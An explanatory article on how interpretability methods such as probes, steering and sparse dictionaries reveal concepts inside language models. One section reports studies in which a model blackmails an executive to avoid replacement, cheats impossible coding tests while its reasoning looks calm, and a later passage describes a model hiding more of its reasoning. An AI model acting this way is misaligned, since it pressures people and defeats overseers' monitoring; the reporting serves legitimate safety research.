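# Conceptual structure inside language models, and how much feature dictionaries reveal of it

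## What does a language model hold besides the text it writes?

A large language model is a neural network that takes a passage of text and computes a probability for every possible next fragment. To produce a reply, software picks one fragment, appends it to the passage and runs the model again. The model computes the probabilities in many steps of arithmetic, each of which produces long lists of numbers that users never see. Interpretability researchers largely study whether those lists contain anything a person would recognise as a concept, such as "French text" or "the Golden Gate Bridge", and whether anyone can extract it.

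One popular way to study the concepts inside a language model is with a feature dictionary, a large learned set of building blocks. Adding a few of these blocks together approximates each list of numbers the model computes as it processes text. Researchers usually learn the blocks by training a small auxiliary network called a sparse autoencoder. How much a dictionary can reveal depends on what the model contains and how the model computes it.

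### From a sentence to the next word

Suppose a user tells a chatbot, "I just took 8000mg of Tylenol." The chatbot's model is almost certainly a transformer, the design used in nearly every current language model.

A tokeniser cuts the message into tokens, which are words, parts of words, digits or punctuation marks from a fixed vocabulary. The model has a table with one vector (an ordered list of numbers) for each token in the vocabulary. It first looks up the vectors for the tokens in the message, then keeps one running vector at each position in the text. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls this running vector the residual stream. The model computes in successive stages called layers, which take their input from the stream and add their output back to it. At any depth, the stream therefore equals the original token vector plus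 everything the earlier layers have added.

The stream is a few hundred numbers wide in small models and tens of thousands wide in large ones. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) analyzes Gaperon, a model with 32 layers and a stream 4,096 numbers wide. The vector at one layer and one position is called an activation.

Each layer has two halves. The attention half moves information between positions, using several heads that work in parallel. For a given position, a head compares that position's vector with itself and with the vector at every earlier position, then converts the comparison scores into positive weights that sum to one. It takes the weighted sum of these vectors, multiplies it by a learned matrix and adds the result to the stream at the current position. Because a head uses no later positions, the vector at "8" in the example cannot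 reflect the drug's name, which comes afterward. The position of "Tylenol" is the first where a vector can combine information about the dose and the drug.

The feed-forward half (also called the MLP) works on each position separately, and its units are called neurons. A neuron multiplies the incoming vector by a fixed list of weights, sums the products and applies a simple non-linear function to get a number n. It then adds n times a second fixed vector, w, to the stream. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, write the output of the whole half-layer as n₁w₁ + n₂w₂ + … , with one term per neuron. On this view, the incoming weights detect a pattern, and w is what the neuron contributes when it detects that pattern. A hypothetical neuron might fire when the text mentions a large dose of a painkiller, though researchers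 dispute how often real neurons are that specific.

A layer typically has four times as many neurons as the residual stream has numbers. Elhage and colleagues point out that by layer 25 of a 50-layer model, a hundred neurons have therefore added to the stream for every number in it. This is one reason to suspect that concepts overlap in the stream, a hypothesis known as superposition.

After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector at the final position by a matrix called the unembedding, which has a column for each token in the vocabulary. This gives every token a score, or logit. Exponentiating the scores and dividing each result by the sum of the results gives the probabilities for the next token. Each layer adds its output to the vector, so, leaving aside some rescaling, a token's score is a sum with one piece from each head, one from each feed-forward layer and one from the original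 token vector.

*Where Is Uncertainty Observed?* (2026) points out that this design makes the residual stream the only channel through which the model's components communicate across layers and positions. If an early layer computes that 8,000 mg is a dangerous dose and a later layer uses that result, the result has to pass through the stream, where a researcher can look for it.

### Activations as data

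A model of Gaperon's dimensions turns a ten-token message into 320 vectors, or about 1.3 million numbers, before it writes the first word of a reply. A researcher can discard the next-word scores and save the vectors as a data set.

The vectors are a fixed function of the text and the model's weights, the parameters set in training, so they contain no new facts about the user. They can contain the result of combining the text with the weights. The message does not mention danger, so the link between 8,000 mg of this drug and danger has to come from the weights.

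Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026), in *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, collected data of this kind from Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model that Anthropic deploys to users. They had the model write short stories in which a character feels a given emotion, with twelve stories on each of 100 topics for each of 171 emotion words. They then ran the stories back through the model and averaged the activations over each text from the fiftieth token onwards. To get a vector for each emotion, they subtracted the average across all the emotions from the average for that emotion. Finally, they removed from each vector the patterns that dominate in emotionally neutral text.

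The model wrote these stories, but the method works on any text. *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?* (Khan, Ather and colleagues, 2026) built eight emotion vectors for two small Qwen models from 7,417 texts in an existing labelled data set.

In one test on Claude, Sofroniew and colleagues changed a single digit in the Tylenol message, in which a user feels great, reports taking either 1,000 or 8,000 mg, and asks for help getting more. At that digit, the early layers showed no clear difference between the two versions. In later layers, the activations for the larger dose lay further along the "terrified" vector, and the gap was pronounced at the colon after "Assistant", the last token before the reply begins. So a number that tracks the seriousness of the situation was available before any word of the answer. As the researchers note, this does not mean that the model felt anything.

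### Directions

"Further along a vector" has an exact meaning, and three numbers are enough to show it. Take an activation h = (2, 1, −1) and a direction d = (0.6, 0.8, 0). A direction is a vector of length one, and d qualifies because 0.36 + 0.64 = 1. To find how far h points along d, multiply the matching entries and add:

2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 + (−1) × 0 = 2.

This number is the projection of h onto d. If d stood for danger, 2 would be how strongly h represents danger. Ablation subtracts the projection times d from h, which leaves nothing along d. Steering adds a chosen multiple of d to h.

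| Operation | Result | Projection onto d |
|---|---|---|
| None: h | (2, 1, −1) | 2 |
| Ablation: h − 2d | (0.8, −0.6, −1) | 0 |
| Steering: h + 3d | (3.8, 3.4, −1) | 5 |

The third entry never changes, because d's third entry is zero. Ablation removes whatever component each activation has along d, so the amount varies, while steering with a fixed multiple adds the same amount to every activation. Neither changes the model's weights. The later layers compute from the altered vector, so, as *Activation-Conditioned Self-Distillation* (2026) notes, the same change can have different effects in different contexts.

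It makes sense to look for concepts in directions rather than in single entries of the vector, because nothing in the architecture of the residual stream makes any one entry special. In principle, one could rotate the entire stream, rotate every matrix that touches it to match, and get a model with identical behaviour. A concept may well be spread over thousands of entries and still correspond to one direction.

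Finding a candidate direction can take as little as one pair of prompts. *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023) uses two prompts with opposite meanings, such as love and hate, and subtracts one activation from the other. In *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023) looked for a direction running from negative to positive sentiment, using template film reviews with a few dozen adjectives. Five methods produced similar directions. When the researchers ablated the direction while a model classified real film reviews, the model lost 76% of its above-chance accuracy. (On a two-way choice, that would take a model from 90% correct to about 60%.) When they steered with increasingly negative multiples of the direction, the model's continuations of a glowing review became more hostile but stayed more or less coherent.

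### King, man, woman, queen

The idea that meaning has a geometry predates the transformer. In *Linguistic Regularities in Continuous Space Word Representations*, Mikolov, Yih and Zweig (2013) studied the word vectors that a neural network learns while learning to predict text. They found that a relation between words tends to correspond to a constant offset between their vectors. For example, subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a vector very close to the one for "queen". This example became the standard illustration of word vectors later that decade. Using the same arithmetic, they correctly answered almost 40% of a set of questions about grammatical form.

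The result that king minus man plus woman gives queen is partly due to a rule in the search for the nearest word. Mikolov, Chen and colleagues (2013), in *Efficient Estimation of Word Representations in Vector Space*, mention in a parenthesis that they discard the question's words before searching. Linzen (2016), in *Issues in evaluating semantic spaces using word analogies*, put those words back, and the nearest word was then the starting word in 93% of cases, so king minus man plus woman usually gives king. Nissim, van Noord and van der Goot (2019), in *Fair is Better than Sensational*, found that allowing the question's words lowered accuracy on the standard test set from 0.74 to 0.21. The offsets between paired words do share a direction, but *Analogies minus analogy test* (2020) finds that the shared part is too weak to bring the result closer to the target word than to the starting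 word.

A word vector of 2013 was also the same in every sentence. The residual stream starts with a similarly fixed vector for each token, then changes with context. Tigges and colleagues tracked the word "doubt" in "Don't doubt it" through GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model. Its projection onto the sentiment direction was negative after the first layer and positive by the tenth, once the model had processed the negation. With a direction found by clustering, the projection flipped in 96% of their 27 negation examples.

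### Three tests of usable structure

To call such structure usable could mean any of three things, and evidence for one of them is not automatically evidence for the others.

The weakest is that someone can read the property out, meaning that a simple procedure predicts it for new texts from the activations alone. The procedure can be a projection or a probe (a small classifier trained on activations). The Tylenol result is an example. A successful reading shows that the information is present in a form that is easy to extract, but the model may not use it.

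A stronger claim is that changing the structure changes behaviour. Sofroniew and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 pairs of activities from a set of 64, asked it to choose one from each pair, and converted its choices into Elo scores, which are used to rate chess players. Steering with the "blissful" vector while the model processed half of the activities raised their scores by 212 points on average, and the "hostile" vector lowered them by 303. The steering vectors were large, half the typical length of an activation, and were applied across the middle layers.

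Any big enough disturbance will change something, so these experiments need a comparison with random directions. In *Nine Emotion Centroids* (2026), ablating one positive-to-negative direction in the model Qwen3-8B cut its accuracy at judging sentiment by 37.2 percentage points. Ablating random directions lowered accuracy by at most 0.88 points in any of the study's three models.

The most demanding test is whether we can learn something from the activations that we can't learn from the output. Anyone can ask a model how it interprets a text, which is easier than recording millions of numbers. The Tylenol reading is less impressive by this test, since a competent chatbot would respond to 8,000 mg with alarm and the user would learn the same thing a second later. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* gives a small example of activations containing something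 the output lacks. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was told to count to five and introspect deeply, and it wrote out the count. Meanwhile, a method that lists the words an activation disposes the model to say found "halfway" and "done", which appear in neither the prompt nor the output. The activations did differ from the output, though anyone watching the model count could have supplied both words.

A structure can do well on one of these tests and poorly on another. Khan and colleagues ran all three on the same emotion directions in Qwen models with 0.5 and 3 billion parameters.

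Probes that used only the projections onto the eight emotion directions classified tweets as positive or negative with 88.66% accuracy in the smaller model and 90.70% in the larger one. Probes that used random directions reached 53 to 54%.

When the researchers scaled the disturbances to equal size, removing the emotion directions from the activations had a modest effect, lowering accuracy on tweets by 2.39 and 1.10 points more in the two models than removing equally many random directions. Without scaling, removing the emotion directions lowered accuracy by more than nine points in both models, while removing random ones lowered it by less than one. That comparison is uneven because the emotion directions account for far more of the activation, 8.10% of its squared length in the larger model against 0.35% for the random set. On film reviews, the scaled differences were 0.66 and 0.57 points,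 and neither was statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

For the last test, they trained a classifier on a measure taken from the model's output, the difference between its log-probabilities for the words "positive" and "negative", with and without the emotion projections. On tweets, adding the projections raised accuracy by 6.26 points in the smaller model and 1.55 in the larger. The researchers then froze the classifiers, some trained on tweets and some on film reviews, and applied them to 20,000 Amazon reviews. There the projections raised accuracy in the smaller model by 1.58 or 0.52 points, depending on the training data. In the larger model, they raised it by 0.04 points or lowered it by 0.30. Sentiment is a hard case for this test because a model readily outputs it when prompted, which leaves little for the activations to add.

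## How can anyone show that a model holds something its text does not say?

Most claims about what a model holds start with a probe, a small classifier like the one Khan and colleagues trained on emotion projections. A researcher runs many texts through the model, saves and labels the activations, and trains the probe to predict the labels from them. The model's own weights stay fixed.

The simplest version is the linear probe. For a yes-or-no property it computes

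p = σ(w · h + b), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ).

Here h is the activation, w is a list of learned weights of the same length, and b is a single learned number. The dot is the same multiply-and-add operation used in a projection. The function σ maps the result to a number between 0 and 1, so p can be read as a probability. Training adjusts w and b until p is high for the examples labelled "yes" and low for the others.

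For the activation h = (2, 1, −1) from before, with w = (1.2, 1.6, 0) and b = −3, w · h = 4, adding b gives 1, and σ(1) is about 0.73. This w points the same way as the direction d = (0.6, 0.8, 0) and is twice as long. A linear probe is therefore a projection with a threshold, and training one finds a direction. For a property with several categories, the probe has one w per category. For a quantity such as latitude, it drops σ and predicts the number w · h + b.

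Researchers keep the rule this simple because a powerful enough classifier could work out the answer from the raw words. Activations add no information to the text, a point central to the analysis in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020). A linear probe can show that the model has already processed the text to the point where one weighted sum of its activations gives the answer.

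### The probe may have learned the task itself

Even a linear probe, which only computes a weighted sum, can memorize its training data. If activations have 4,096 entries, the probe has 4,097 numbers to adjust, so it can almost always fit 4,097 training examples perfectly, whatever their labels. Researchers reduce this problem by scoring probes on examples held out of training, but the same words turn up in both sets. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) gives the example of a part-of-speech probe that learns to map "walk" to "verb". It would score well on new sentences containing "walk" even if the model represented nothing about grammar.

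Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a baseline for this. Give every word in the vocabulary a random label, so that "walk" might always count as an adverb and "river" always as a verb. Relabel the whole data set accordingly and train the same kind of probe on it. The model cannot have learned these labels, since the researcher has just made them up, so any success must come from the probe's own capacity to memorise. They then define

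selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

Suppose two probes reach 97% accuracy on parts of speech, but one gets 70% on the random labels and the other gets 92%. Their selectivities are 27 and 5 points, so the second result is much weaker evidence about the model. Hewitt and Liang found that linear probes were more selective than small neural networks with similar accuracy. The choice of measure also changed their conclusion about ELMo, a 2018 language model. Probes on its first layer were slightly more accurate at tagging parts of speech, but probes on its second layer were substantially more selective.

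Low selectivity does not prove that the model lacks the property. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of the field, treats it as inconclusive because the probe may or may not have relied on the structure of interest.

The random labels are also a problem because they ignore context. A good tagger has to use context to decide whether "love" is a noun or a verb, but a control task gives "love" the same label everywhere. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* argues that the best possible system for such a task would just memorise each word's label and guess the most common label for words it has not seen. The control therefore measures skill at a different and fairly easy task.

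*Probing via Prompting* (2022) ran into a related difficulty. Its method has the language model itself output the label, without a separate classifier. It scored 74.48% on random part-of-speech labels, only 19.80 points below its score on the real ones. That gap would make it the least selective probe in the comparison, but a different test in the same study ranked it the most selective. The study attributes the contradiction to the assumption that activations contain nothing useful for a random task. In fact, they contain the word's identity, which determines the label in a control task.

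A control probe has to be able to use any shortcut the real probe could plausibly take. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), researchers copied activations out of a model's written reasoning, one at a time, and recorded which ones recovered the right answer. They then trained probes to predict those successes. Activations from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting an activation's position. To rule this out, the researchers shuffled the success labels among activations from the same position and trained control probes on the shuffled labels.

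Each probe's score is the chance that it ranks a random success above a random failure, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1. All 50 real probes scored higher than their shuffled controls, and the average gaps were large, at 0.284 in Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 in Qwen 2.5 7B.

### Decoding a property and using it

The other objection is that the model may not use the information a probe finds, and no control task can answer it. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2021), in *Amnesic Probing*, tested this on BERT, a Google model that fills in missing words. They removed the directions that carry a linguistic property, such as part of speech, and measured how much worse BERT became at predicting words. How well a probe could read a property was a poor guide to how much removing that property hurt BERT's predictions. Some information is present in the activations but not used, perhaps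 as a by-product of computing something else.

To show that a model uses the information in an activation, someone has to change the activation and watch the output. Ways to do this include ablation, steering, and patching, which means copying an activation from one run of the model into another. All three can mislead, because an edited activation may be unlike any the model produces by itself, and the model can respond to it in arbitrary ways. An intervention is most convincing when it has a specific, predicted effect that would be hard to get by accident. The best-known example comes from a board game.

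### The board inside Othello-GPT

Othello is played on an eight-by-eight board. Players take turns placing discs, and each move must trap a line of the opponent's discs, which then change colour. One move can flip discs in several directions, so the current position is not obvious from a list of past moves.

Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small transformer on such lists, with eight layers and a residual stream 512 numbers wide. They trained it only to predict the next move in 20 million games of random legal moves, written as sequences of square names, and never gave it the rules or a picture of a board. After training, its top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time. The researchers also trained a version without the games that begin with one of the four possible opening moves, about a quarter of all possible games. On those missing games,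 that version's top prediction was still illegal only 0.02% of the time, so it had not simply memorised sequences.

They then trained probes to classify each square as empty, black or white. Linear probes had error rates above 20% at every layer, while non-linear probes, which had one additional layer of neurons, got the error down to 1.7%. As a control, the same non-linear probes were tested on an untrained copy of the network. Their error rate there was 26.2%, so the probes' capacity cannot explain the difference between the two networks.

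Li and colleagues also tested whether the model used this internal board to choose moves. They chose one square in a position and adjusted the activations until the probe's output showed a different disc there. If the model used the board, its predictions should now match the legal moves for the altered position. They counted the moves that were wrongly included or left out. The average was 2.68 errors without the edit and 0.12 with it. For altered positions that no sequence of legal play can reach, the averages were 2.59 and 0.06. Those boards could not have appeared in training, so it is hard to see how the model could get their legal moves right without computing them from something like a board.

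In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) found that the earlier linear probes had been trained to detect the wrong concept. The model tracks whether a disc belongs to the player about to move or to the opponent, and black and white swap those roles every turn. Until then, the probes' failure had counted against the view that models store concepts as directions.

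A linear probe could not reliably tell black discs from white ones because a disc's colour depends on a product of two variables. Let m be +1 if the disc belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent. Let t be +1 when black is to move and −1 when white is. The disc is black exactly when m × t = +1, and a weighted sum cannot compute a product. When Nanda and colleagues labelled the squares "mine", "yours" and "empty" instead, linear probes exceeded 99% accuracy in the later layers. Adding multiples of the resulting directions to the residual stream changed the predicted moves about as reliably as the earlier, more complicated edits had.

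This episode is a warning about negative results. A property can look absent or tangled because the researcher's labels don't match the categories the model uses.

Later work both supports and qualifies the finding. In *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven kinds of language model on the game, including Llama 2 and Qwen2.5, and found that they learned similar board features. But in *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, jylin04 and colleagues (2024) found that the model works out the board using many separate rules, each covering a narrow local pattern, rather than a compact general procedure.

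In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), Vafa, Chen and colleagues tested whether Othello models treat two different move lists alike when both lead to the same position. The model trained on random games did well, but the one trained on championship games did not, even though most of its moves were legal. In a follow-up, *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), Vafa, Chang and colleagues further trained a model to reconstruct the board. Some of its boards were wrong but had the same legal moves as the true ones. That would make sense if the model mainly keeps what it needs to predict the next move.

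Despite these qualifications, Othello-GPT is still one of the clearest demonstrations that a model uses what it represents internally. But it is a tiny model trained on a single board game, in which the exact state of every square is known.

### Maps of place and time

Gurnee and Tegmark (2023) studied this question in ordinary language models in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*. They gave Meta's Llama 2 models, which have 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, the names of places, historical figures and artworks, as well as news headlines. The world dataset alone had almost 40,000 places. For each input, they saved the activation at the last token, then trained linear probes on these activations to predict latitude and longitude for places and dates for the rest.

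With thousands of entries per activation, an unrestricted fit would memorise noise. They therefore used ridge regression, which chooses the weights W to minimise

‖Y − HW‖² + λ‖W‖².

Each row of H is one activation, and the matching row of Y is its true value. The first term is the prediction error, and the second penalises large weights, with λ setting the size of the penalty. They measured success by R² on names held out of training. R² is the share of the variation in the true values that the predictions account for.

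In the 70-billion-parameter model, R² was 0.91 for places around the world, 0.86 for places in the United States and 0.84 for the dates of historical figures, but only 0.36 for places within New York City. Larger models did better throughout. Non-linear probes added very little, unlike in the first Othello study. The predicted positions, when plotted, form a recognisable, somewhat smeared map of the world.

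To test how much of that map came from the probe itself, Gurnee and Tegmark trained probes without any places from one country, then used them to locate that country's towns. The probes did clearly worse than usual, though still much better than chance. So part of the ordinary score came from the probe learning roughly where each country's names belong, and part came from a geometry that extends to places the probe was not trained on.

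*Language Encodes Geographical Information* (Louwerse and Zwaan, 2009) showed that cities' relative positions can be estimated just from statistics of how their names appear in newspapers, because newspapers mention neighbouring towns in similar contexts. A model that compresses such statistics could end up with coordinates in its activations without ever using them as a map. Reading them out shows that they are there and easy to extract, but not that the model answers "Which city is further north?" by comparing two numbers.

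Gurnee and Tegmark found single neurons that respond to place or time and ran some small interventions on them, but their main result, the map, comes from decoding. The evidence that models use such information is stronger for dates. In *Monotonic Representation of Numeric Properties in Language Models*, Heinzerling and Inui (2024) looked for directions that track quantities such as a person's year of birth. When they moved the activation for a name along the birth-year direction, the model gave later and later years. An accidental disturbance would be unlikely to produce such an orderly shift.

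### Facts that a model ranks correctly and does not state

Maps and boards show that activations have structure, but they don't show that a model holds more than it says, since a chatbot can also answer when asked where Paris is. In *Inside-Out*, Gekhman and colleagues (2025) directly compared models' internals with their output to test whether models hold more facts than they express.

Their definition of knowledge depends on ranking. Each question has a set of correct answers (there may be several phrasings) and a set of wrong ones, and a scoring method gives each answer a number. The degree of knowledge, K, is the share of pairs of one correct and one wrong answer in which the correct answer scores higher. For example, two correct answers and three wrong ones make six pairs, and if the correct answer scores higher in four of them, K is about 0.67. K equals 1 only if every correct answer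 scores higher than every wrong one.

For external scores, Gekhman and colleagues used the probability that the model gives to the answer's text and the probability that it says "true" when asked whether the answer is right. For the internal score, they trained a linear probe on the model's activations to tell correct answers from wrong ones. They say a model has hidden knowledge when the internal K is higher than the best external K.

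This comparison is fairer than checking one reply against one probe. A model may fail to state a fact because of an unlucky sample or odd phrasing, and the ranking removes much of that noise. Allowing the external side to use "true or false" questions also covers cases where a model recognises an answer it would not have produced.

The tests used Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B, which have 7 to 9 billion parameters. The questions covered four relations, such as who wrote a book or which company made a product, and the researchers sampled 1,000 answers to each question. Internal scores were higher than external ones in every model. The average relative gap was 40%, but it ranged from 14% in Llama to 57% in Gemma.

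In the most extreme cases, the internal K was 1, yet none of the 1,000 sampled answers was right. This limits the common practice of improving accuracy by sampling many answers and choosing the best, because no method of choosing helps if the right answer is never sampled. When the right answer was among the samples, picking the one the probe scored highest raised accuracy by a relative 12% over the model's default answer.

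The main weakness of the measure is that the probe was trained on labelled answers and the external scores were not, which could explain some of the gap. Gekhman and colleagues tried to limit this advantage by training the probe on questions the model already answered correctly, so that it would learn what a correct answer looks like in the activations and pick up few new facts. The probe might still learn what a typical record label or manufacturer looks like, which would help it reject implausible answers without any information about the true one. Another reason for caution comes from *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, in which Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) found that probes for detecting a model's errors often failed on data sets unlike those used in training, so there is probably no universal direction for "correct".

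In this study, the activations distinguish the right answer from the wrong ones better than the output does, so some of that information goes unused somewhere between the middle layers and the reply. The study does not establish that the models use any of it.

### Emotion vectors that change decisions

Sofroniew and colleagues tested whether a production model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, uses its representations of emotion. They built their emotion vectors by averaging and subtracting activations, without training a classifier, so there is little reason to worry that a probe learned the task itself. The vectors could still have been passive markers of emotional text, but steering with them shifted the model's preferences, which is one sign that they influence what it does. Experiments on more serious behaviour give a better idea of how large that influence is.

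In one scenario, the model works as an email assistant at a fictional company. It learns from the messages that it is about to be replaced, and that the executive in charge of the replacement is having an affair. An early, unreleased version of Sonnet 4.5 blackmailed the executive in 22% of trials. Steering it with the "desperate" vector raised the rate to 72%, and steering with "calm" lowered it to zero. Moderate steering with anger also increased blackmail, but with stronger steering the model tended to expose the affair to the whole company, and so lost its leverage.

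A second experiment used programming tasks whose requirements no honest solution could meet, although a trick would pass the tests. The model cheated about 5% of the time when its activations were steered against "desperate" and about 70% of the time when they were steered towards it. In some of these runs the written reasoning stayed orderly and showed no sign of distress, which makes this the study's most relevant result for anyone who monitors a model by reading its output.

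None of this shows that Claude feels desperate. The vectors respond to the emotions of users and fictional characters as well as to the assistant's situation. Sofroniew and colleagues also found that the vectors mostly track whichever emotion is relevant to the current text, rather than a lasting mood. A novelist needs a concept of despair to write what a desperate character does next, and a model writing the part of an assistant may use its concept in the same way. The researchers use the term "functional emotions" for representations that influence behaviour as an emotion might, and they leave open whether any experience goes with them. Steering cannot settle that question, because it would change behaviour in the same way whether or not the model experienced anything.

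### Reasoning that never reaches the text

Current chatbots usually write out intermediate steps, known as a chain of thought, before they answer. A model that answers immediately has to do any intermediate steps in its activations. For example, a model asked who is married to the singer of a certain song first needs the singer's name, which appears in neither the question nor the answer.

Biran, Gottesman and colleagues (2024) found such missing names in the activations. *Hopping Too Late* reports that models tend to work out the missing name in their early layers and look up the second fact in later ones. When a model failed, it was often because the first step finished too late, after the layers that could have used its result. The researchers tested this by patching an activation from a late layer back into an earlier one, which gave the model a second pass through the layers in between.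 For up to 66% of the questions a model had got wrong, at least one such patch produced the right answer. This is evidence that models use the missing names as well as hold them, although a question counted as fixed if any of many possible patches worked.

Models of late 2026 can reason much further without writing anything down. One small test compared OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra with its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, on 24 prompts, most of them chains of linked facts. Both models had to answer immediately, and OpenAI's software reported no hidden reasoning tokens. One set of questions asked for the chemical element whose atomic number equals the number of letters in an inventor's surname. A capital city's airport is named after the inventor, and the questions identified that capital in different ways.

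| How the question identifies the capital | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| By name: Belgrade | 100% | 30% |
| As the farthest-downstream capital on the Danube | 70% | 0% |
| The same, with the Danube described as the longest river through Ulm | 62% | 4% |
| The same, with Ulm described as Einstein's birthplace | 20% | 0% |

Each figure comes from 20 or 50 attempts, so the difference between 70% and 62% could easily be due to chance. It is clearer that accuracy falls as the chain gets longer, and that Astra can follow a chain a few links further than Sol. Astra did at least as well as Sol on all 24 prompts, though both scored zero on a cipher.

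*Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* takes a broader measure, using 37 sets of tasks. It plots Astra's success rate against the time people need for each task and fits a curve that uses the same function σ as a probe. The model's time horizon is the time at which this curve crosses 50%. Without written reasoning, Astra scored 100% on a test that requires looking up as many as ten linked items in turn, 77% on a set of competition mathematics problems, and only 31% on the sudoku puzzles.

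The horizon is hard to estimate precisely. Astra scored at least 98% on ten of the task sets, which leaves little for a curve to fit, and the raw estimate from the short-answer tasks was two and a half hours. When the researchers added ten imaginary sets of very long tasks and assumed Astra would fail all of them, the estimate fell to about 19 minutes. Leaving out the sets Astra had nearly mastered gave about nine minutes. The researchers settled on a range of eight minutes to an hour, with 15 to 40 minutes most likely. These modeling choices considerably affect the estimate but not the scores on individual tasks.

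A variation on the test suggests where the computation happens. The researchers added the numbers from 1 to 500 after each question and again required an immediate answer. Accuracy on the competition mathematics rose by 12.4 percentage points, although the numbers contain no information about the problem. They do give the layers 500 more positions at which to compute before the answer is due. On difficult science questions the gain was only 3.7 points, perhaps because those depend more on recalling facts.

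Part of Astra's advantage may come from its design. The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* describes a technique that improved the model's performance and makes it reveal less of its "thinking". The technique is reportedly a form of looping, in which activations go through the same layers more than once before the model produces a token. This resembles the second pass that Biran and colleagues created by patching, but Astra's is built in. The UK's AI Security Institute tested Astra before its release. The country's AI minister, quoted in The Stack, said the institute found that Astra can solve significantly harder problems without showing its reasoning and has more control over what appears in the reasoning it does show.

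These measurements support a different inference than a probe does. If Astra answers a newly invented chain of questions correctly, and no shortcut or lucky guess explains it, it must have computed the middle steps and used them. The score does not show which activations held those steps or what they contained. A probe can find them only if someone already suspects what they are and has labels for them, as Othello's "black" and "white" showed. This seriously limits probes when the goal is to discover what a model is computing, and it is the main reason to want a method that extracts directions without anyone specifying in advance what to look for.

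## How does a feature dictionary work?

Single neurons are the obvious place to look for a model's concepts without using labels. If every neuron stood for one concept, a list of neurons would also be a list of those concepts.

Many neurons respond to several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that fires on academic citations, English dialogue, Korean text and the requests that web browsers send to servers. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic, though work in 2026 has questioned how common they are. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a model gives concepts overlapping directions because it has more concepts to store than it has neurons or dimensions.

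### Three concepts in two dimensions

Suppose a model's activations are only two numbers long, but it needs to track three concepts, A, B and C. It can point their directions 120 degrees apart:

a = (1, 0), b = (−0.5, 0.87), c = (−0.5, −0.87).

The projection of any of these directions onto another is −0.5. When only A is active, at strength 1, the activation is a, and its projections onto the three directions are (1, −0.5, −0.5). The two values of −0.5 are interference caused by the overlap. A ReLU, a function that turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged, changes the projections to (1, 0, 0), which are the correct strengths of the three features.

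| Active concepts | Activation | Projections onto a, b, c | After the ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 0) | (1, −0.5, −0.5) | (1, 0, 0) |
| A and B | (0.5, 0.87) | (0.5, 0.5, −1) | (0.5, 0.5, 0) |
| A, B and C | (0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) |

When two concepts are active, the readout detects both, but at half their true strength. When three are active, their directions cancel out and the readout detects none of them.

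The arrangement works well only if the concepts are sparse, meaning that each is usually inactive. If each concept is independently active on 1% of tokens, about 1% of the tokens with any active concept have more than one. If each is active on half of tokens, that figure is 57%, and the readout is wrong more often than right.

*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) showed that small networks can learn to store more variables than they have dimensions. Each network was trained to compress a list of artificial variables into fewer numbers and then reconstruct the list through a ReLU. In one experiment, five variables of differing importance had to fit into two dimensions. When the variables were nearly always active, the network stored the two most important ones at right angles and dropped the rest. When each variable was zero 80% of the time, it stored four, in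 two pairs pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon. Networks without the ReLU never stored more variables than they had dimensions.

A real model has far more room. A space with n dimensions has at most n directions at exact right angles to each other, but the number of directions that are almost at right angles grows exponentially with n. Any two of these directions interfere only slightly, although many small interferences can add up. Elhage and colleagues say it is very unclear how much of their results from toy models carries over to real networks.

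Neurons can also be polysemantic without superposition. Bricken and colleagues trained models in which usually only one neuron fired at a time, which rules superposition out, and the neurons still responded to mixtures. They explain this with an example in which a neuron can only be on or off, and there are four equally common contexts, each with a different next word. If the neuron fires in only one context, the model predicts that context's word perfectly but splits its prediction evenly among three words the rest of the time, for an average loss of ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If the neuron fires in two contexts, the model always splits its prediction between two words, and the loss is ln 2, or about 0.69. Training favours the mixed neuron because its loss is lower.

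### Working back from the activations

In the toy example we know the three directions, but with a real model a researcher has only the activations and must work out both the directions and how strongly each is active. This problem is called sparse coding, or dictionary learning, and researchers studied it in the 1990s as a way to describe images. The goal is to find a set of directions such that every data point is close to a sum of just a few of them.

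Knowing the directions is not enough to determine the strengths. The activation (0.5, 0.87) equals a + b, but it also equals 2a + 2b + c, because a, b and c sum to zero, and infinitely many other combinations fit too. If we assume that few concepts are active, we choose a + b because it has the fewest terms, and this correctly recovers a and b at full strength. Compressed sensing, a branch of mathematics, studies when this kind of recovery works. Here it fails if all three concepts are active at full strength, because they sum to (0, 0), and the sparsest explanation of (0, 0) is that no concept is active.

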